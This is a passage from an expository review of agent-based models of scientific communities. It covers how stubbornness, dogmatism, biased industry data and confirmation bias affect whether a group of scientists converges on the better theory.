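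A permanent holdout is also more stubborn than she needs to be. The champions in the theorem by Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also bring their community to the best theory in the end, even though they return to their favourites ever more rarely. Over 10,000 rounds, a champion of B would spend only about ten rounds on it out of loyalty, compared with 10,000 for a holdout, and the champion's share of wasted tests shrinks towards zero. But if everyone else has abandoned A, a champion of A produces evidence about it much more slowly than a holdout would.

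### When one side has more dogmatists

In the deduction, the number of holdouts on each side does not affect which theory the open-minded scientists settle on. If a community of 100 had 30 holdouts for B and one for A, the other 69 would still settle on A, because they follow the accumulated results, which favour A. The 30 holdouts would only raise the share of wasted tests to 30 per cent.

The numbers matter much more if people adopt each other's opinions without looking at any evidence. In one simulation of this, 1,681 agents are placed on a square grid, and a fifth of them start with each of five opinions, numbered 1 to 5. Some agents with opinion 1 or 5 are dogmatists, who never change their minds. At every step, agents try to persuade someone nearby. The listener adopts the speaker's opinion with a probability of at most 5 per cent, and less if their opinions are far apart. In most versions,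 agents who can remember holding only one opinion gradually become closed to all others.

After 100 steps, two extreme camps with equal numbers of dogmatists each have about 38 per cent of the population on average, and each of the three middle camps has less than 10 per cent. If one extreme camp has 1.8 times as many dogmatists as the other, it ends up larger in more than 98 per cent of runs. With twice as many, it has more than half the population on average. Adding more dogmatists brings smaller gains, but at 4.75 times as many, the weaker camp finishes with fewer members than it had at the start.

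No opinion in this model is true or better supported than another, so the more dogmatic camp has the advantage whatever it believes. Some agents who end up immovable were open to persuasion at first but became closed because everyone around them agreed, and they might have changed their minds in a different neighbourhood.

Scientists fall somewhere between the two models. They read published results, but no one can check every result in a field, so they take much on trust from teachers and colleagues. The more they rely on trust, the more a surplus of dogmatists on one side can decide the outcome. A lone holdout for the better theory can then no longer count on her data to persuade the others.

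### When the holdout's results are skewed

Holdouts help a community only if their reports are accurate. *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (Holman and Bruner, 2015) examines what happens when they aren't, with a focus on companies that fund research to promote a product. Its main example is DES, a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. By 1954, four randomized trials with more than 2,000 women had found no benefit, and the largest found that DES increased miscarriages. Manufacturers kept recommending it, and in the 1960s doctors still wrote about 100,000 prescriptions a year.

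In the model, drug A works in 51 per cent of cases and drug B in 50 per cent. Ordinary doctors prescribe whichever drug they think is better and share their results honestly. A drug company tests only B, and its results come from a distribution with a success rate higher than B's true rate. With a bias of 0.03, B appears to work in 53 per cent of the company's cases.

If all the doctors begin with accurate beliefs, they prescribe A, and the company is the only source of new data on B. Their estimate of B then rises towards 0.53 until B looks better than A. Some doctors switch to B and get honest results, which bring the estimate back down. They return to A, but this leaves the company as the only source of data on B again, so the community never stays on A.

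Holman and Bruner ran the simulation for 2,000 rounds and analysed the second half. Six doctors on a wheel network used the better drug 42 per cent of the time. Doctors on the complete network used it 63 per cent of the time, because everyone could learn from the few who were checking the company's claims.

A short calculation explains most of this. If the company's trials make up a share *s* of all the data on B, the estimated success rate of B is 0.50 + 0.03*s*. This equals A's 0.51 when *s* is one third, which requires the doctors together to run two trials of B for each one the company runs. If the company produces as much data as one doctor, an average of two of the six doctors must be testing B at any time. That leaves 67 per cent of prescriptions for A, close to what Holman and Bruner found on the complete network.

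With a bias of 0.08, it would take seven doctors to cancel out the company's influence, and there are only six. The better drug should then disappear from use, and in Holman and Bruner's fixed network doctors almost stopped prescribing it.

The company resembles the permanent tester of B in the earlier deduction, who also never gives up and shares everything she finds. The outcomes differ because the company's data are biased. The more the permanent tester publishes, the closer everyone's estimate of B comes to its true success rate, which is below A's. The company's results are drawn from that rate plus a bias, so more of its data push the estimate towards a figure above A's. By the same reasoning, a bias smaller than the real difference between the drugs could not keep the doctors from converging. With a bias of 0.005, for instance, B would appear to succeed in 50.5 per cent of the company's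 cases, which is still worse than A.

Holman and Bruner's remedy is to let doctors choose whom to trust. Each doctor uses a standard statistical test to compare a colleague's latest results with her own beliefs. If the difference could be due to chance, she gives that colleague more weight in future, and otherwise less. With a bias of 0.08, doctors who could do this prescribed the better drug 80 per cent of the time. Large biases were easier to deal with than small ones, because the doctors noticed them sooner. But a few doctors sometimes kept listening to the company, because its earlier data had shaped their beliefs about the drug and so its new results no longer surprised them.

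The same filter could lead a community to discount an honest holdout. In an earlier example, seven scientists had learned as students that A works in only 40 per cent of cases, and a newcomer then recorded 500 successes in 1,000 trials. Her result is more than six standard errors above what they expect, and Holman and Bruner's doctors begin to lose trust at about two. A community using this rule would start to discount the newcomer, although her results were accurate and nobody else was testing A.

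## Simulations of confirmation bias in groups

In Holman and Bruner's model, doctors lose trust in a colleague whose results keep surprising them. Gabriel and O'Connor (2024), in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, instead modelled scientists who judge each result separately and are more likely to ignore it the less it fits their beliefs. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that agrees with one's existing opinions. In this model the bias usually makes the group more accurate, although psychologists mostly regard it as a failing.

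Gabriel and O'Connor kept Zollman's myopic scientists, their weak starting tallies and the success rates of 0.500 and 0.499, but added a filter on what the scientists learn from one another. (A is again the better theory here, although Gabriel and O'Connor swap the labels.)

### How the filter works

In each round, a scientist first adds her own 1,000 trials to her tally, and she never rejects them. She then considers her colleagues' results one at a time. For each of them she works out *L*, the probability that her current tally for that theory gives to exactly this number of successes. She accepts the result with probability

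*L*ᵗ

where *t* measures the strength of her bias. If she accepts the result, she adds all of it to her tally, and otherwise she ignores it completely. When *t* is 0 she accepts everything, as Zollman's scientists do.

If *L* is 0.1, she accepts the result with probability 0.56 when *t* is 0.25, 0.32 when *t* is 0.5, and just under 0.18 when *t* is 0.75. This example makes the scientists look more open-minded than they are, because *L* is nearly always much smaller than 0.1. A batch of 1,000 trials can produce any number of successes from 0 to 1,000, and even the likeliest number is improbable:

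| What she believes about the theory, and what a colleague reports | *L* | *t* = 0.25 | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The illustration above | 0.1 | 56% | 32% | 18% |
| She is certain that it works half of the time; 500 successes | 0.025 | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| She thinks every number of successes equally likely; any result | 0.001 | 18% | 3% | 0.6% |

Results will rarely be exactly 500. A scientist who knows such a theory's success rate accepts, on average, about 36 per cent of the results it produces when *t* is 0.25, 13 per cent when *t* is 0.5 and 5 per cent when *t* is 0.75. With six colleagues and *t* at 0.5, she therefore learns from fewer than one of them per round on average, even if she agrees with them about everything, whereas on a cycle without bias she would learn from two.

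Much of the filter's effect may therefore come from reduced communication rather than from bias. Gabriel and O'Connor compare the filter to removing links from the network, since both weaken the scientists' influence on one another. Simulating scientists who ignore the same share of results at random would show how much the bias contributes.

The filter also differs from the usual idea of confirmation bias because it does not depend on which theory a result supports. A supporter of A who expects it to work half the time is as suspicious of 550 successes as of 450. Gabriel and O'Connor therefore tried a second version, in which the scientist considers only which theory a result favours. She accepts the result with the probability she gives to that theory doing better if each were tried 1,000 times, again raised to the power *t*. In this version too, more bias made groups more accurate.

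The example of seven scientists on the complete network shows how the first filter can protect a theory. Without bias, the user of A who recorded 510 successes drops A after seeing the other two users' results of 475 and 485. When *t* is 0.5, she has about a 7 per cent chance of accepting the result of 475 and about a 10 per cent chance of accepting the result of 485. She rejects both five times out of six, which leaves her estimate of A at about 0.51.

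She is even less likely to accept results for B. She has run no trials of it, so she gives a small probability to almost every possible number of successes, and she accepts each of the four results for B with a probability of about 3 per cent. If she started with a low opinion of B, she will probably keep testing A, much as she did on the cycle, where she couldn't see the bad results. But if her starting guess about B was much too high, the filter also makes her unlikely to correct it.

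### More bias, more accuracy and longer delays

In 2026, Gabriel and O'Connor published *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, a teaching version of the model for groups of 3 to 11 scientists who all see each other's results. They simulated 1,000 groups for each combination of group size and bias. The share of groups that agreed on the better theory rose with *t* at every group size.

Biased groups also took longer to agree. Every unbiased group agreed within 10,000 rounds. When *t* was 0.25 or 0.5, Gabriel and O'Connor ran the simulations for 20,000 rounds, and more than 99 per cent of groups had agreed by the end. When *t* was 0.75, they ran them for 30,000 rounds, and up to 5 per cent of groups were still divided. Under Zollman's cutoff of 10,000 rounds, some of the most biased groups' successes would count as failures.

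In the 2024 paper, more bias also improved accuracy on cycles, wheels and random networks. On random networks in which each pair of scientists had an even chance of being linked, and with *t* at 0.25, 76 per cent of groups of four agreed on the better theory. This rose to 95 per cent for groups of nine and 99.7 per cent for groups of 25, so stronger bias could hardly improve accuracy further. When Gabriel and O'Connor allowed scientists to reject even their own results, accuracy also rose, to 82 per cent in groups of four.

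As with sparse networks, the benefit depends on the problem being hard. If the worse theory succeeds at a rate of 0.475 instead of 0.499, nearly every group finds the better one without any bias. But making the problem harder doesn't always make bias more useful. When each scientist ran only 10 trials per round, groups did worse overall, and bias helped them less than with 1,000 trials. Gabriel and O'Connor, who had not expected this, explain that 10 trials can produce only 11 results, so each is fairly probable and the scientists reject fewer of them. For a theory that works half of the time, the most likely result has a probability of 25 per cent with 10 trials and 2.5 per cent with 1,000. The same value of *t* therefore represents a much weaker bias when studies are small than when they are large.

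### When scientists discard results for good

In a stronger version of the model, scientists discard every result whose probability falls below a fixed threshold. Some groups then split into camps that never merge, even though everyone keeps sharing results, which Gabriel and O'Connor call polarization. Polarization became more common as they raised the threshold, and it happened almost every time when scientists accepted only very probable results.

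Polarization prevents groups from agreeing on the wrong theory as well as the right one, so it isn't obvious that it does harm overall. Gabriel and O'Connor therefore also counted how many individual scientists ended up with the better theory. High thresholds lowered this number. Low ones made little difference, and cutoffs of 20 to 30 per cent did best "by a hair". (Cutoffs this high must refer to something broader than the probability of one exact number of successes, which would hardly ever reach them.)

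An earlier example shows why it matters whether a scientist listens rarely or never. Seven scientists had been taught that A works only 40 per cent of the time, an opinion worth 10,000 trials, and then saw a newcomer record 500 successes in 1,000. Each of the seven would give this result a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. Each would accept it about one time in 260 with *t* at 0.25, one time in 68,000 with *t* at 0.5, and one time in 18 million with *t* at 0.75. If they instead rejected every result less probable than a fixed threshold, they would always discard this one at any threshold above 2 in 10 billion.

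Accepting one time in 260 is enough to change her mind eventually, if the newcomer keeps testing A. Rejecting a result for A leaves her tally for A unchanged, so she is no less likely to accept the next such result. Sooner or later she accepts one, and her estimate of A rises slightly, which makes her more than twice as likely to accept another result of 500. Her opinion improves slowly because A's unluckiest results surprise her least, so she accepts them most often. But even those are usually better than she expected, so her estimate keeps rising.

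Under the threshold rule, her tally for A also stays the same, but this guarantees that she will discard the next result of 500 as well. The only results for A she might accept are those bad enough to match her low opinion of it.

For a real research community, a chance of one in 18 million per round is practically zero. Gabriel and O'Connor acknowledge that if they had stopped their simulations early, the two kinds of bias would have looked much more alike. Someone watching two camps of scientists ignore each other for 20 years could not tell from that alone whether the camps would ever agree.

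### Whether it can be right to ignore free evidence

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person who wants the best expected outcome should never turn down free evidence. Suppose a doctor is sure that treatment B cures 60 per cent of patients, and thinks treatment A is equally likely to cure 80 per cent or 20 per cent. She expects A to cure 50 per cent, so she chooses B. Somebody then offers to tell her how one patient fared on A. If the patient recovered, her expectation for A rises to 68 per cent and she switches to A. If not, it falls to 32 per cent and she stays with B. The two outcomes are equally likely, so she can expect a cure rate of 64 per cent if she accepts the offer, compared with 60 per cent if she refuses.

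Whatever a scientist learns, she can still make the choice she would have made without it, so she cannot expect to lose by learning it. If some results would lead her to a better choice, she can expect to gain.

Gabriel and O'Connor's scientists ignore free evidence and are more likely to find the better theory. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which concerns what one person can expect from a decision. Zollman's unbiased scientists follow Good's advice, and each makes the best choice for her next round of trials, given what she knows. But their choices also determine what evidence they will have later, and when they all drop A, nobody runs the trials that could have corrected them.

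A scientist who planned ahead could accept every result and still test A now and then. Myopic scientists can't do this, so they keep testing A only while their opinion of it stays high. In this model, ignoring evidence therefore makes up for a fault in how scientists choose their work. Gabriel and O'Connor say that whether a scientist should ignore evidence depends on her goals. Ignoring it can help her community reach the truth eventually, but meanwhile she passes up information that would, on average, make her own choices more successful and, if she is a doctor, lead to better treatment for her patients.

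The philosopher Paul Smart proposed in 2018 that some intellectual vices in individuals, including confirmation bias, are virtues in groups. He calls this "Mandevillian intelligence", after Bernard Mandeville, who argued in the eighteenth century that private vices could bring public benefits. Gabriel and O'Connor's model shows that this can happen. They also point out an advantage of simulations, which is that it is hard to prove outside one that a stubborn person is being irrational. Someone who resists data on vaccine safety may have reasons to distrust the medical establishment, but the scientists in the model have no such reasons, because all their colleagues report honestly.

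However, Gabriel reported in 2025 that another bias, the illusory truth effect (people's tendency to believe what they have heard repeatedly), makes a network less likely to reach true beliefs. Whether confirmation bias itself benefits a group may depend on what its members exchange.

### Bias in the exchange of arguments

In *The Wisdom of the Small Crowd*, Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2023) simulated groups that discuss a yes-or-no question without running any trials. Each member starts with a random degree of belief in the true answer, and the group's average is above one half. A randomly chosen member then gives an argument for the side she favours, and everyone else updates. This continues until everyone is almost certain of one answer or the other.

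The strength of an argument is a number *x*, which is how many times more probable the argument would be if the claim were false than if it were true. Arguments against the claim have an *x* above 1, and arguments for it have an *x* below 1. An unbiased listener whose belief in the claim is *b* changes it to

*b* / (*b* + *x*(1 − *b*))

A biased listener who leans towards the claim first multiplies *x* by

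2(1 − *b*)ᵞ / (*b*ᵞ + (1 − *b*)ᵞ)

This factor is below 1, so she underrates arguments against the claim and overrates those in its favour. A listener who leans the other way makes the opposite mistake, and an undecided listener makes neither. The bias grows with the listener's confidence and with γ, which lies between 0 and 1.

If γ is 0.5 and the listener is 80 per cent sure of the claim, the factor is two thirds. An opposing argument with an *x* of 2 then lowers her belief to 75 per cent, whereas it would lower an unbiased listener's to 67 per cent. If she is more than 90 per cent sure, the factor drops below one half and the same argument makes her more confident, raising her belief from 95 per cent to 96, for example. She thus moves further from her opponents, while Gabriel and O'Connor's most biased scientists at worst learn nothing from theirs. Strongly biased groups often ended up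 permanently divided.

Baccini and colleagues simulated 30,000 discussions for each setting, in groups of 11 to 501 members. Before the discussion, most members favoured the true answer in about 84 per cent of groups. After a discussion among unbiased members, that share fell to 65 per cent for groups of 11 and 52 per cent for groups of 501. When all members were equally biased, stronger bias raised the share in small groups, though never above the original 84 per cent, and had no clear effect in the largest. Baccini and colleagues say that bias helped "for the wrong reasons", because biased members changed their minds less often and so the discussion did less damage.

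Discussion is probably so harmful here because supporters of the false answer have arguments just as strong as those of its opponents. Talking for longer gives the group no better evidence about who is right. In Gabriel and O'Connor's model, delay improves the evidence because scientists who keep testing an unpopular theory produce results that reflect its true success rate. But in Baccini and colleagues' model, delay only preserves the opinions people already had, which were mostly correct because the groups' average belief favoured the truth from the start.

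Bias helped these groups more when it was stronger among the members who began with the true answer. Groups of every size then did better than unbiased ones, but they did worse when bias was stronger among those who began with the false answer. Nobody could arrange the favourable case without already knowing the answer, but it may sometimes arise by itself. Baccini and colleagues cite experiments with logical and mathematical problems, in which people who have found the solution are seldom talked out of it and usually persuade the others.

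Baccini and colleagues also argue that their biased listeners may be reasoning well. An argument can prompt someone to check whether the claim fits her other beliefs, and a good fit is some evidence that the claim is true. Under certain assumptions, a listener who counts both the argument and the fit will update exactly as the biased rule prescribes. But this defence requires each check to provide new evidence. If she counts the same good fit again with each argument, she is double-counting evidence.

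### Bias that exaggerates differences

A third group of modellers also found that moderate bias helps, but for a different reason. Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk (2024), in *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, used a model that psychologists apply to people and animals learning from rewards. An agent chooses between two options, each of which pays either +1 or −1. She then changes her estimate of an option's value by a fraction of her error:

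new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (payoff − old estimate)

Every agent sees all the other agents' choices and payoffs. A biased agent uses a higher learning rate for results that support her latest choice, whether a reward from the option she picked or a penalty from the other one. In the main comparison, biased agents used a rate of 0.15 for supporting results and 0.05 for opposing ones, a bias strength of 3, while unbiased agents used 0.10 for all results.

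These agents choose partly at random, picking the option they rate higher more often when their two estimates are further apart, so they aren't myopic in Zollman's sense. Suppose the options pay +1 in 90 per cent and 70 per cent of trials and −1 otherwise, giving average payoffs of 0.8 and 0.4. An agent with accurate estimates picks the better option only about 83 per cent of the time. If a biased agent keeps to the better option while her colleagues test the other, the update rule takes her estimates to about 0.93 and −0.13. With a gap this wide, she would pick the better option about 99 per cent of the time, more often than the unbiased agent, even though her estimates are less accurate.

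Confirmation bias can keep a scientist on the worse option after a bad start. If she keeps choosing it while her colleagues test the better one, her estimates approach 0.75 for the worse option and 0.50 for the better. She continues to prefer the worse option even though she sees all her colleagues' rewards.

In simulations with these payoffs, Bergerot and colleagues found that unbiased agents in groups of five chose the better option 84 per cent of the time after 1,000 trials. This rose to 95 per cent with a bias strength of 3, but only to 87 per cent with a strength of 9. Pairs did much worse with strong bias, choosing the better option 69 per cent of the time at a strength of 9, compared with 85 per cent when unbiased. The two strongly biased agents often settled on different options. In larger groups, at least one agent was more likely to be testing the neglected option, and most groups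 of five ended in agreement.

The best bias strength was between 2 and 3 when at least one option paid off in more than half of trials. When the two options paid off in only 30 and 10 per cent of trials, performance improved with stronger bias until it levelled off, and even pairs did not polarize.

Both this study and Gabriel and O'Connor's conclude that moderate bias helps a group and that too much can divide it. But the benefit has a different cause in each, so the studies support each other less than their agreement suggests. Gabriel and O'Connor's scientists benefit because they test both theories for longer. Bergerot and colleagues' agents benefit because bias exaggerates the difference they see between the options, so they choose the worse one less often. This exaggeration would not help Zollman's scientists, who always work on the theory they rate higher, however small the difference.

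Polarization disappeared when Bergerot and colleagues made the agents choose more randomly, because each agent then tried the option it rated lower often enough to learn about it. They also caution that psychologists can mistake other habits for this bias. For example, people who tend to repeat their previous choices can appear to have learned more from good news than from bad.

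## What stubbornness costs in the models, and when it stops helping

Strong priors, slow switching and the confirmation bias that Gabriel and O'Connor model all help a community by keeping a rival theory under test for longer. All three also delay agreement on the better theory, because scientists who are slow to drop it after unlucky results are just as slow to drop the worse one.

Frey and Šešelja's slow switchers reached lasting agreement on the better theory sooner than scientists who switched at once, so they seem to escape this trade-off. In that model, a community that chooses wrongly always recovers, but usually after a very long time, and a wait of ten rounds is short by comparison. In Zollman's model, a wrong choice is usually permanent, so the delay has to be weighed against the risk of error.

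### How long the work has to last

In an invented example, a quick community settles on one theory after 100 rounds and is right 70 per cent of the time. A stubborn community settles after 2,000 rounds and is right 90 per cent of the time. Until they settle, both split their tests evenly between the two theories. If the work lasts *T* rounds, and *T* is at least 2,000, the better theory gets on average this many rounds' worth of tests:

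Quick community: 50 + 0.7(*T* − 100) = 0.7*T* − 20

Stubborn community: 1,000 + 0.9(*T* − 2,000) = 0.9*T* − 800

The two are equal when *T* is 3,900.

| Length of the work | Quick community | Stubborn community |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 rounds | 680 | 500 |
| 2,000 rounds | 1,380 | 1,000 |
| 3,900 rounds | 2,710 | 2,710 |
| 10,000 rounds | 6,980 | 8,200 |

The stubborn community is behind for the first 3,900 rounds, although it is more likely to end up with the better theory. More generally, if the quick community settles after *t*₁ rounds and is right with probability *q*₁, and the stubborn one settles after *t*₂ rounds and is right with probability *q*₂, they draw level at

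*T* = [*t*₂(*q*₂ − ½) − *t*₁(*q*₁ − ½)] / (*q*₂ − *q*₁)

The time needed to catch up has the gain in accuracy in its denominator, so if the gain is small, catching up takes very long. If the stubborn community were right only 75 per cent of the time, it would need 9,600 rounds.

The value of catching up depends on how much the theories' success rates differ. With Zollman's rates of 0.500 and 0.499, and seven scientists who each run 1,000 trials per round, the stubborn community leads by about 8,500 successes out of some 35 million after 10,000 rounds. Choosing the worse theory does little harm when the two are almost equally good, which is also when scientists are most likely to choose it.

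However, theories that look equally good at first may not stay that way. Frey and Šešelja point out that the bacterial and acid theories of peptic ulcers seemed equally promising in the early twentieth century, but antibiotics now cure around 90 per cent of ulcers and antacids less than 30 per cent. A community that settles on the wrong theory while the two are hard to tell apart may later lose far more than its early results suggest.

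Delay can also do serious harm. Wu and O'Connor (2021) warn that the mechanisms that keep scientific practice diverse can backfire when a community needs to agree quickly on a successful theory. In medicine, for example, some patients get the worse treatment in every extra round of disagreement.

### When the problem is easy or data are plentiful

A stubborn community's delay is worthwhile only if a quicker community would often be wrong. Rosenstock and colleagues investigated when the delay is worthwhile in sparse networks, which slow a community down in a similar way. They used an early version of Zollman's model, in which doctors know that an old drug works half the time and think that a new drug is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor prescribes the drug she thinks is more likely to be better. The new drug is in fact better, but the doctors will never find this out if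 they all return to the old one.

Rosenstock and colleagues varied the new drug's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the size of the group from 4 to 100, and the number of trials per doctor in each round from one to several thousand. For each combination they ran at least 10,000 simulations and compared the cycle with the complete network. With ten doctors and 1,000 trials each per round, the cycle's advantage soon disappeared as the new drug improved:

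| New drug's success rate | Chance that 1,000 trials make it look worse than the old drug | How much more often the cycle finds the better drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.501 | 46% | Largest advantage |
| 0.51 | 25% | Less than 2 percentage points |
| 0.525 | 5% | No difference |

The middle column, calculated from the binomial distribution, shows why. When the new drug is clearly better, few batches of results are misleading, so it matters little how many people see the misleading ones.

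Smaller batches instead increased the cycle's advantage. Doctors need about the same total amount of data to make up their minds whatever the batch size, but with small batches they reconsider more often and have more chances to be misled by a short run of bad luck.

Large groups gained little from sparse connections even when the drugs were almost equally good. With 100 doctors and a success rate of 0.501 for the new drug, doctors in the complete network found the better drug 99.12 per cent of the time, and those on the cycle always found it. But the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle took 1,977. According to the formula above, the cycle would need about 111,000 rounds to make up for its delay. This is an overestimate, because many doctors on the cycle will have chosen the better drug long before the last one does. But even if doctors on the cycle used the better drug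 in nine tenths of their tests before settling, the cycle would still need about 21,000 rounds.

The complete network did not find the better drug more often than the cycle in any of these simulations. When the problem was easy, the sparser cycle was simply slower.

### What this implies for stubbornness

Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to restrict communication in small communities with small studies and similar theories, since these communities are already short of data. They suggest "more stubborn or exploratory agents" instead, who would keep investigating both theories while learning from everyone's results, but they do not report any simulations of stubborn scientists. However, a scientist with a strong prior in Zollman's model tests only her favourite theory, so she would not keep investigating both on her own.

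Rosenstock and colleagues came closest to testing this recommendation when they studied a model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which eight scientists occasionally try the option that looks worse. The cycle earned more on average than the complete network when the scientists did this 5 per cent of the time, but less when they did it 35 per cent of the time. Zollman found a similar reversal with strong priors. Rosenstock and colleagues then made the better option easier to recognize, either by raising its average payoff or by making the payoffs less variable, and neither network had much of an advantage at either rate.

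The benefit of strong priors should shrink in the same way, but the loss they cause does not. In an earlier example on the complete network, six of seven scientists had strong priors against A, the better theory, and took about 2,900 rounds to switch to it. If the true success rates of A and B were 0.55 and 0.50 instead of 0.500 and 0.499, they would switch after only about 59 rounds, but each round of using B would lose fifty times as many successes. In either case, the six lose about 17,500 successes compared with using A from the start.

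Strong priors give scientists some protection against choosing a theory by luck on the hard problem, but almost no benefit on the easy one. If scientists had started the easy problem with weak priors, a single round of results would have moved them to theory A about 99.8 per cent of the time.

### Different meanings of communication

The danger that stubbornness guards against also depends on what scientists tell one another. In Zollman's model they share results. Other modellers have them share opinions instead, and often reach different conclusions about whether more communication is better. Assaad argues in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (2025) that the two groups of modellers are studying different things under the same name.

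To show this, Assaad simulated groups of ten scientists investigating a hypothesis that is in fact true. In each of 100 rounds, every scientist gets one new result, which supports the hypothesis with a fixed probability of between 0.51 and 0.9. Assaad then compared four ways of communicating, using the same results for each:

| What the scientists exchange | What each scientist does with it |
| --- | --- |
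| Nothing | Relies on her own results |
| Results | Adds her neighbours' results to her own |
| Degrees of belief | Moves halfway from the belief her own results support to her neighbours' average |
| Verdicts | Counts each neighbour's "I believe it" or "I don't" as one more result |

When everyone interpreted the evidence correctly, exchanging results worked best, followed by averaging beliefs. Exchanging verdicts was usually worse than exchanging nothing, and whole groups often became certain that the hypothesis was false.

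A short calculation shows how this happens. If results are right 60 per cent of the time, a favourable result multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by 1.5 and an unfavourable one multiplies them by two thirds. Suppose that an undecided scientist gets a favourable result, but all eight of her neighbours say that they don't believe the hypothesis. Her odds fall from 1 to

1.5 × (2/3)⁸ ≈ 0.06

so she now gives the hypothesis a probability of only 5.5 per cent. Her neighbours may all have been swayed by the same few unlucky results, but she treats their verdicts as eight new pieces of evidence. If they repeat them in the next round, she counts them again.

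Assaad also ran simulations in which each scientist interpreted evidence with a random bias for or against the hypothesis. When the evidence was weak, exchanging results was now worse than exchanging nothing, because a biased scientist misread her colleagues' results as well as her own. Averaging worked best, because opposite errors tended to cancel out.

The scientists who exchanged nothing were completely stubborn towards their colleagues. When nobody was biased, they did better than those who exchanged verdicts but worse than those who exchanged results. Resisting colleagues' opinions can therefore be useful even when ignoring their data would be a mistake.

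This comparison does not test whether stubbornness can save a neglected theory, because Assaad's scientists receive new evidence every round whatever they believe, unlike scientists in a bandit problem. Assaad also averaged the results over networks in which scientists had two to eight neighbours, so the averages do not show whether sparse or dense networks do better.

Opinions can be worth sharing if they reflect the strength of the evidence behind them. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated scientists choosing between two theories of combustion. In the older theory, burning substances release something called phlogiston and should lose weight, while in the newer one they take up oxygen and should gain weight. Half of the scientists observed only how much gas a substance took up, and the other half observed only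 how much weight it gained.

When the scientists shared only what they expected to observe under each theory, those who measured gas favoured phlogiston and those who measured weight favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups favoured oxygen. Unlike the verdicts in Assaad's model, these reports of support were graded, so scientists with strong evidence could influence colleagues who had little. A community might remain divided even if none of its members is stubborn, because they share their predictions but not how well each theory has done.

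Economists who study how people learn from one another's choices have also found no general rule about the effect of network density. In a model from *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026), a denser network can help or harm even people who reason perfectly, depending on the kind of information they receive.

### Whether such simple models apply to real science

Small changes to the assumptions can remove or reverse these results, so it is unclear how much they show about real scientists. Rosenstock and colleagues called reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation" for real communities in an early draft, but in the published version they claimed only that their results should make people less confident that sparse networks help in practice.

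Rosenstock and colleagues still valued Zollman's model as an illustration of what might happen, but Frey and Šešelja doubt that showing a possibility is enough. They borrow a caricature from Paul Pfleiderer, a finance scholar, in which a modeller ignores liver disease, drink-driving, job loss and every other effect of alcohol except the pleasant buzz. The modeller then proves that people should drink whenever they are awake. The proof may be valid, but nobody learns anything about drinking from it. Frey and Šešelja object that a model with so many unrealistic assumptions gives no indication of what would happen if one of them changed.

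They therefore want modellers to vary their models' parameters, as Rosenstock and colleagues did, and to replace unrealistic assumptions with more realistic ones. Zollman's result about sparse networks held up poorly under both kinds of change. Frey and Šešelja report that Borg and colleagues also failed to reproduce it in a model where scientists exchange arguments.

Frey and Šešelja's own results on slow switching have passed only some of these tests. The results held when they varied how often the theories' success rates shifted, but they used only one waiting period, ten rounds, and one margin, 0.1. They also say that modellers still need to relate the effect of strong priors to the ulcer case. Their criticism of the sparse-network result therefore doesn't establish that stubbornness is a more realistic remedy.

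Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, calls the explanations provided by untested models "epistemically opaque" because they identify a possible cause without making clear under what conditions it would operate. She also describes Mayo-Wilson and Zollman's argument that a modeller who only wants to illustrate a possibility need not validate the model and can rely on plausibility arguments and simplified historical cases. This is enough to defend the claim that stubbornness could help a community, but advising a particular field would also require knowing whether its problems are hard, how much data it produces and which theories its stubborn members favour.

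Smaldino and colleagues draw on several kinds of model to argue more broadly that varied initial beliefs, slow switching, sparse networks, communication errors and several other mechanisms all work by prolonging transient diversity. They compare this to research on altruism, in which biologists proposed many separate explanations before recognizing that each relied on cooperators being more likely to interact with one another.

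One model that Smaldino and colleagues discuss, a game devised by Derex and Boyd, has little in common with a bandit problem. Players combine ingredients into a medicine against a virus, and successful medicines can become ingredients in better ones. Populations divided into small groups that met only occasionally did better than populations in which everyone could see everything at once. The separate groups developed different medicines, which they could later combine. Agreement between such different models makes it less likely that the benefit of diversity results only from Zollman's assumptions.

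But the models share important assumptions. Smaldino and colleagues list four: the problem is well defined, it is so complex that individuals are unlikely to find the best solution alone, everyone agrees on how good each solution is, and everyone cooperates. If scientists disagree about what counts as success for a theory, none of these models shows that prolonging the disagreement will help them. Smaldino and colleagues acknowledge that differences in perspective can then lead to stalemate.

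Their principle also concerns the quality of the solution a group eventually converges on. A community cannot use it to decide how stubborn to be, because too much stubbornness may prevent the group from converging at all. Nobody can tell in advance whether a disagreement will be transient.

Experimental support is mixed. In a large 2012 study, Mason and Watts found that fully connected groups did best even on complex problems. Smaldino and colleagues explain that the participants, unlike simulated agents, kept trying different solutions even though they could all see one another's. This is compatible with their principle, but it weakens the case for making scientists more stubborn. If people already preserve enough diversity when they share everything, more stubbornness may only slow them down.

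## Pursuing a theory without believing it

In Zollman's model, stubbornness helps by keeping someone at work on a theory that her colleagues have dropped. If she doubted the theory but ran the same 1,000 trials, everyone who saw the results would still add the same successes and failures to their tallies. A community might therefore get the same benefit from a scientist who accepts that the evidence is against the theory but works on it anyway.

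### Reasons to work on a theory and reasons to believe it

The philosopher of science Larry Laudan argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that scientists judge theories for two purposes, to decide which to accept and which to pursue. Accepting a theory means treating it as true, and Laudan thought this should depend on how well the theory has solved problems so far. Pursuing a theory means working on it to see what it can do, and for this he recommended the theory with the highest rate of progress. Suppose an established theory has solved 200 problems, but only 2 in the past decade, while a newer theory has solved 15, including 12 in the past decade. By Laudan's standards, it is reasonable to accept the established theory and pursue the newer one.

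Laudan's rule gives young theories a chance, but it cannot revive a theory that everyone has abandoned, because a theory makes no progress when nobody works on it. Justin, Šešelja and colleagues suggest in *The Mix Matters* that the rule could be built into a bandit model by letting agents choose the option whose success rate has grown most. In Zollman's version of the model, the true success rates never change, so these agents would mostly be responding to random variation.

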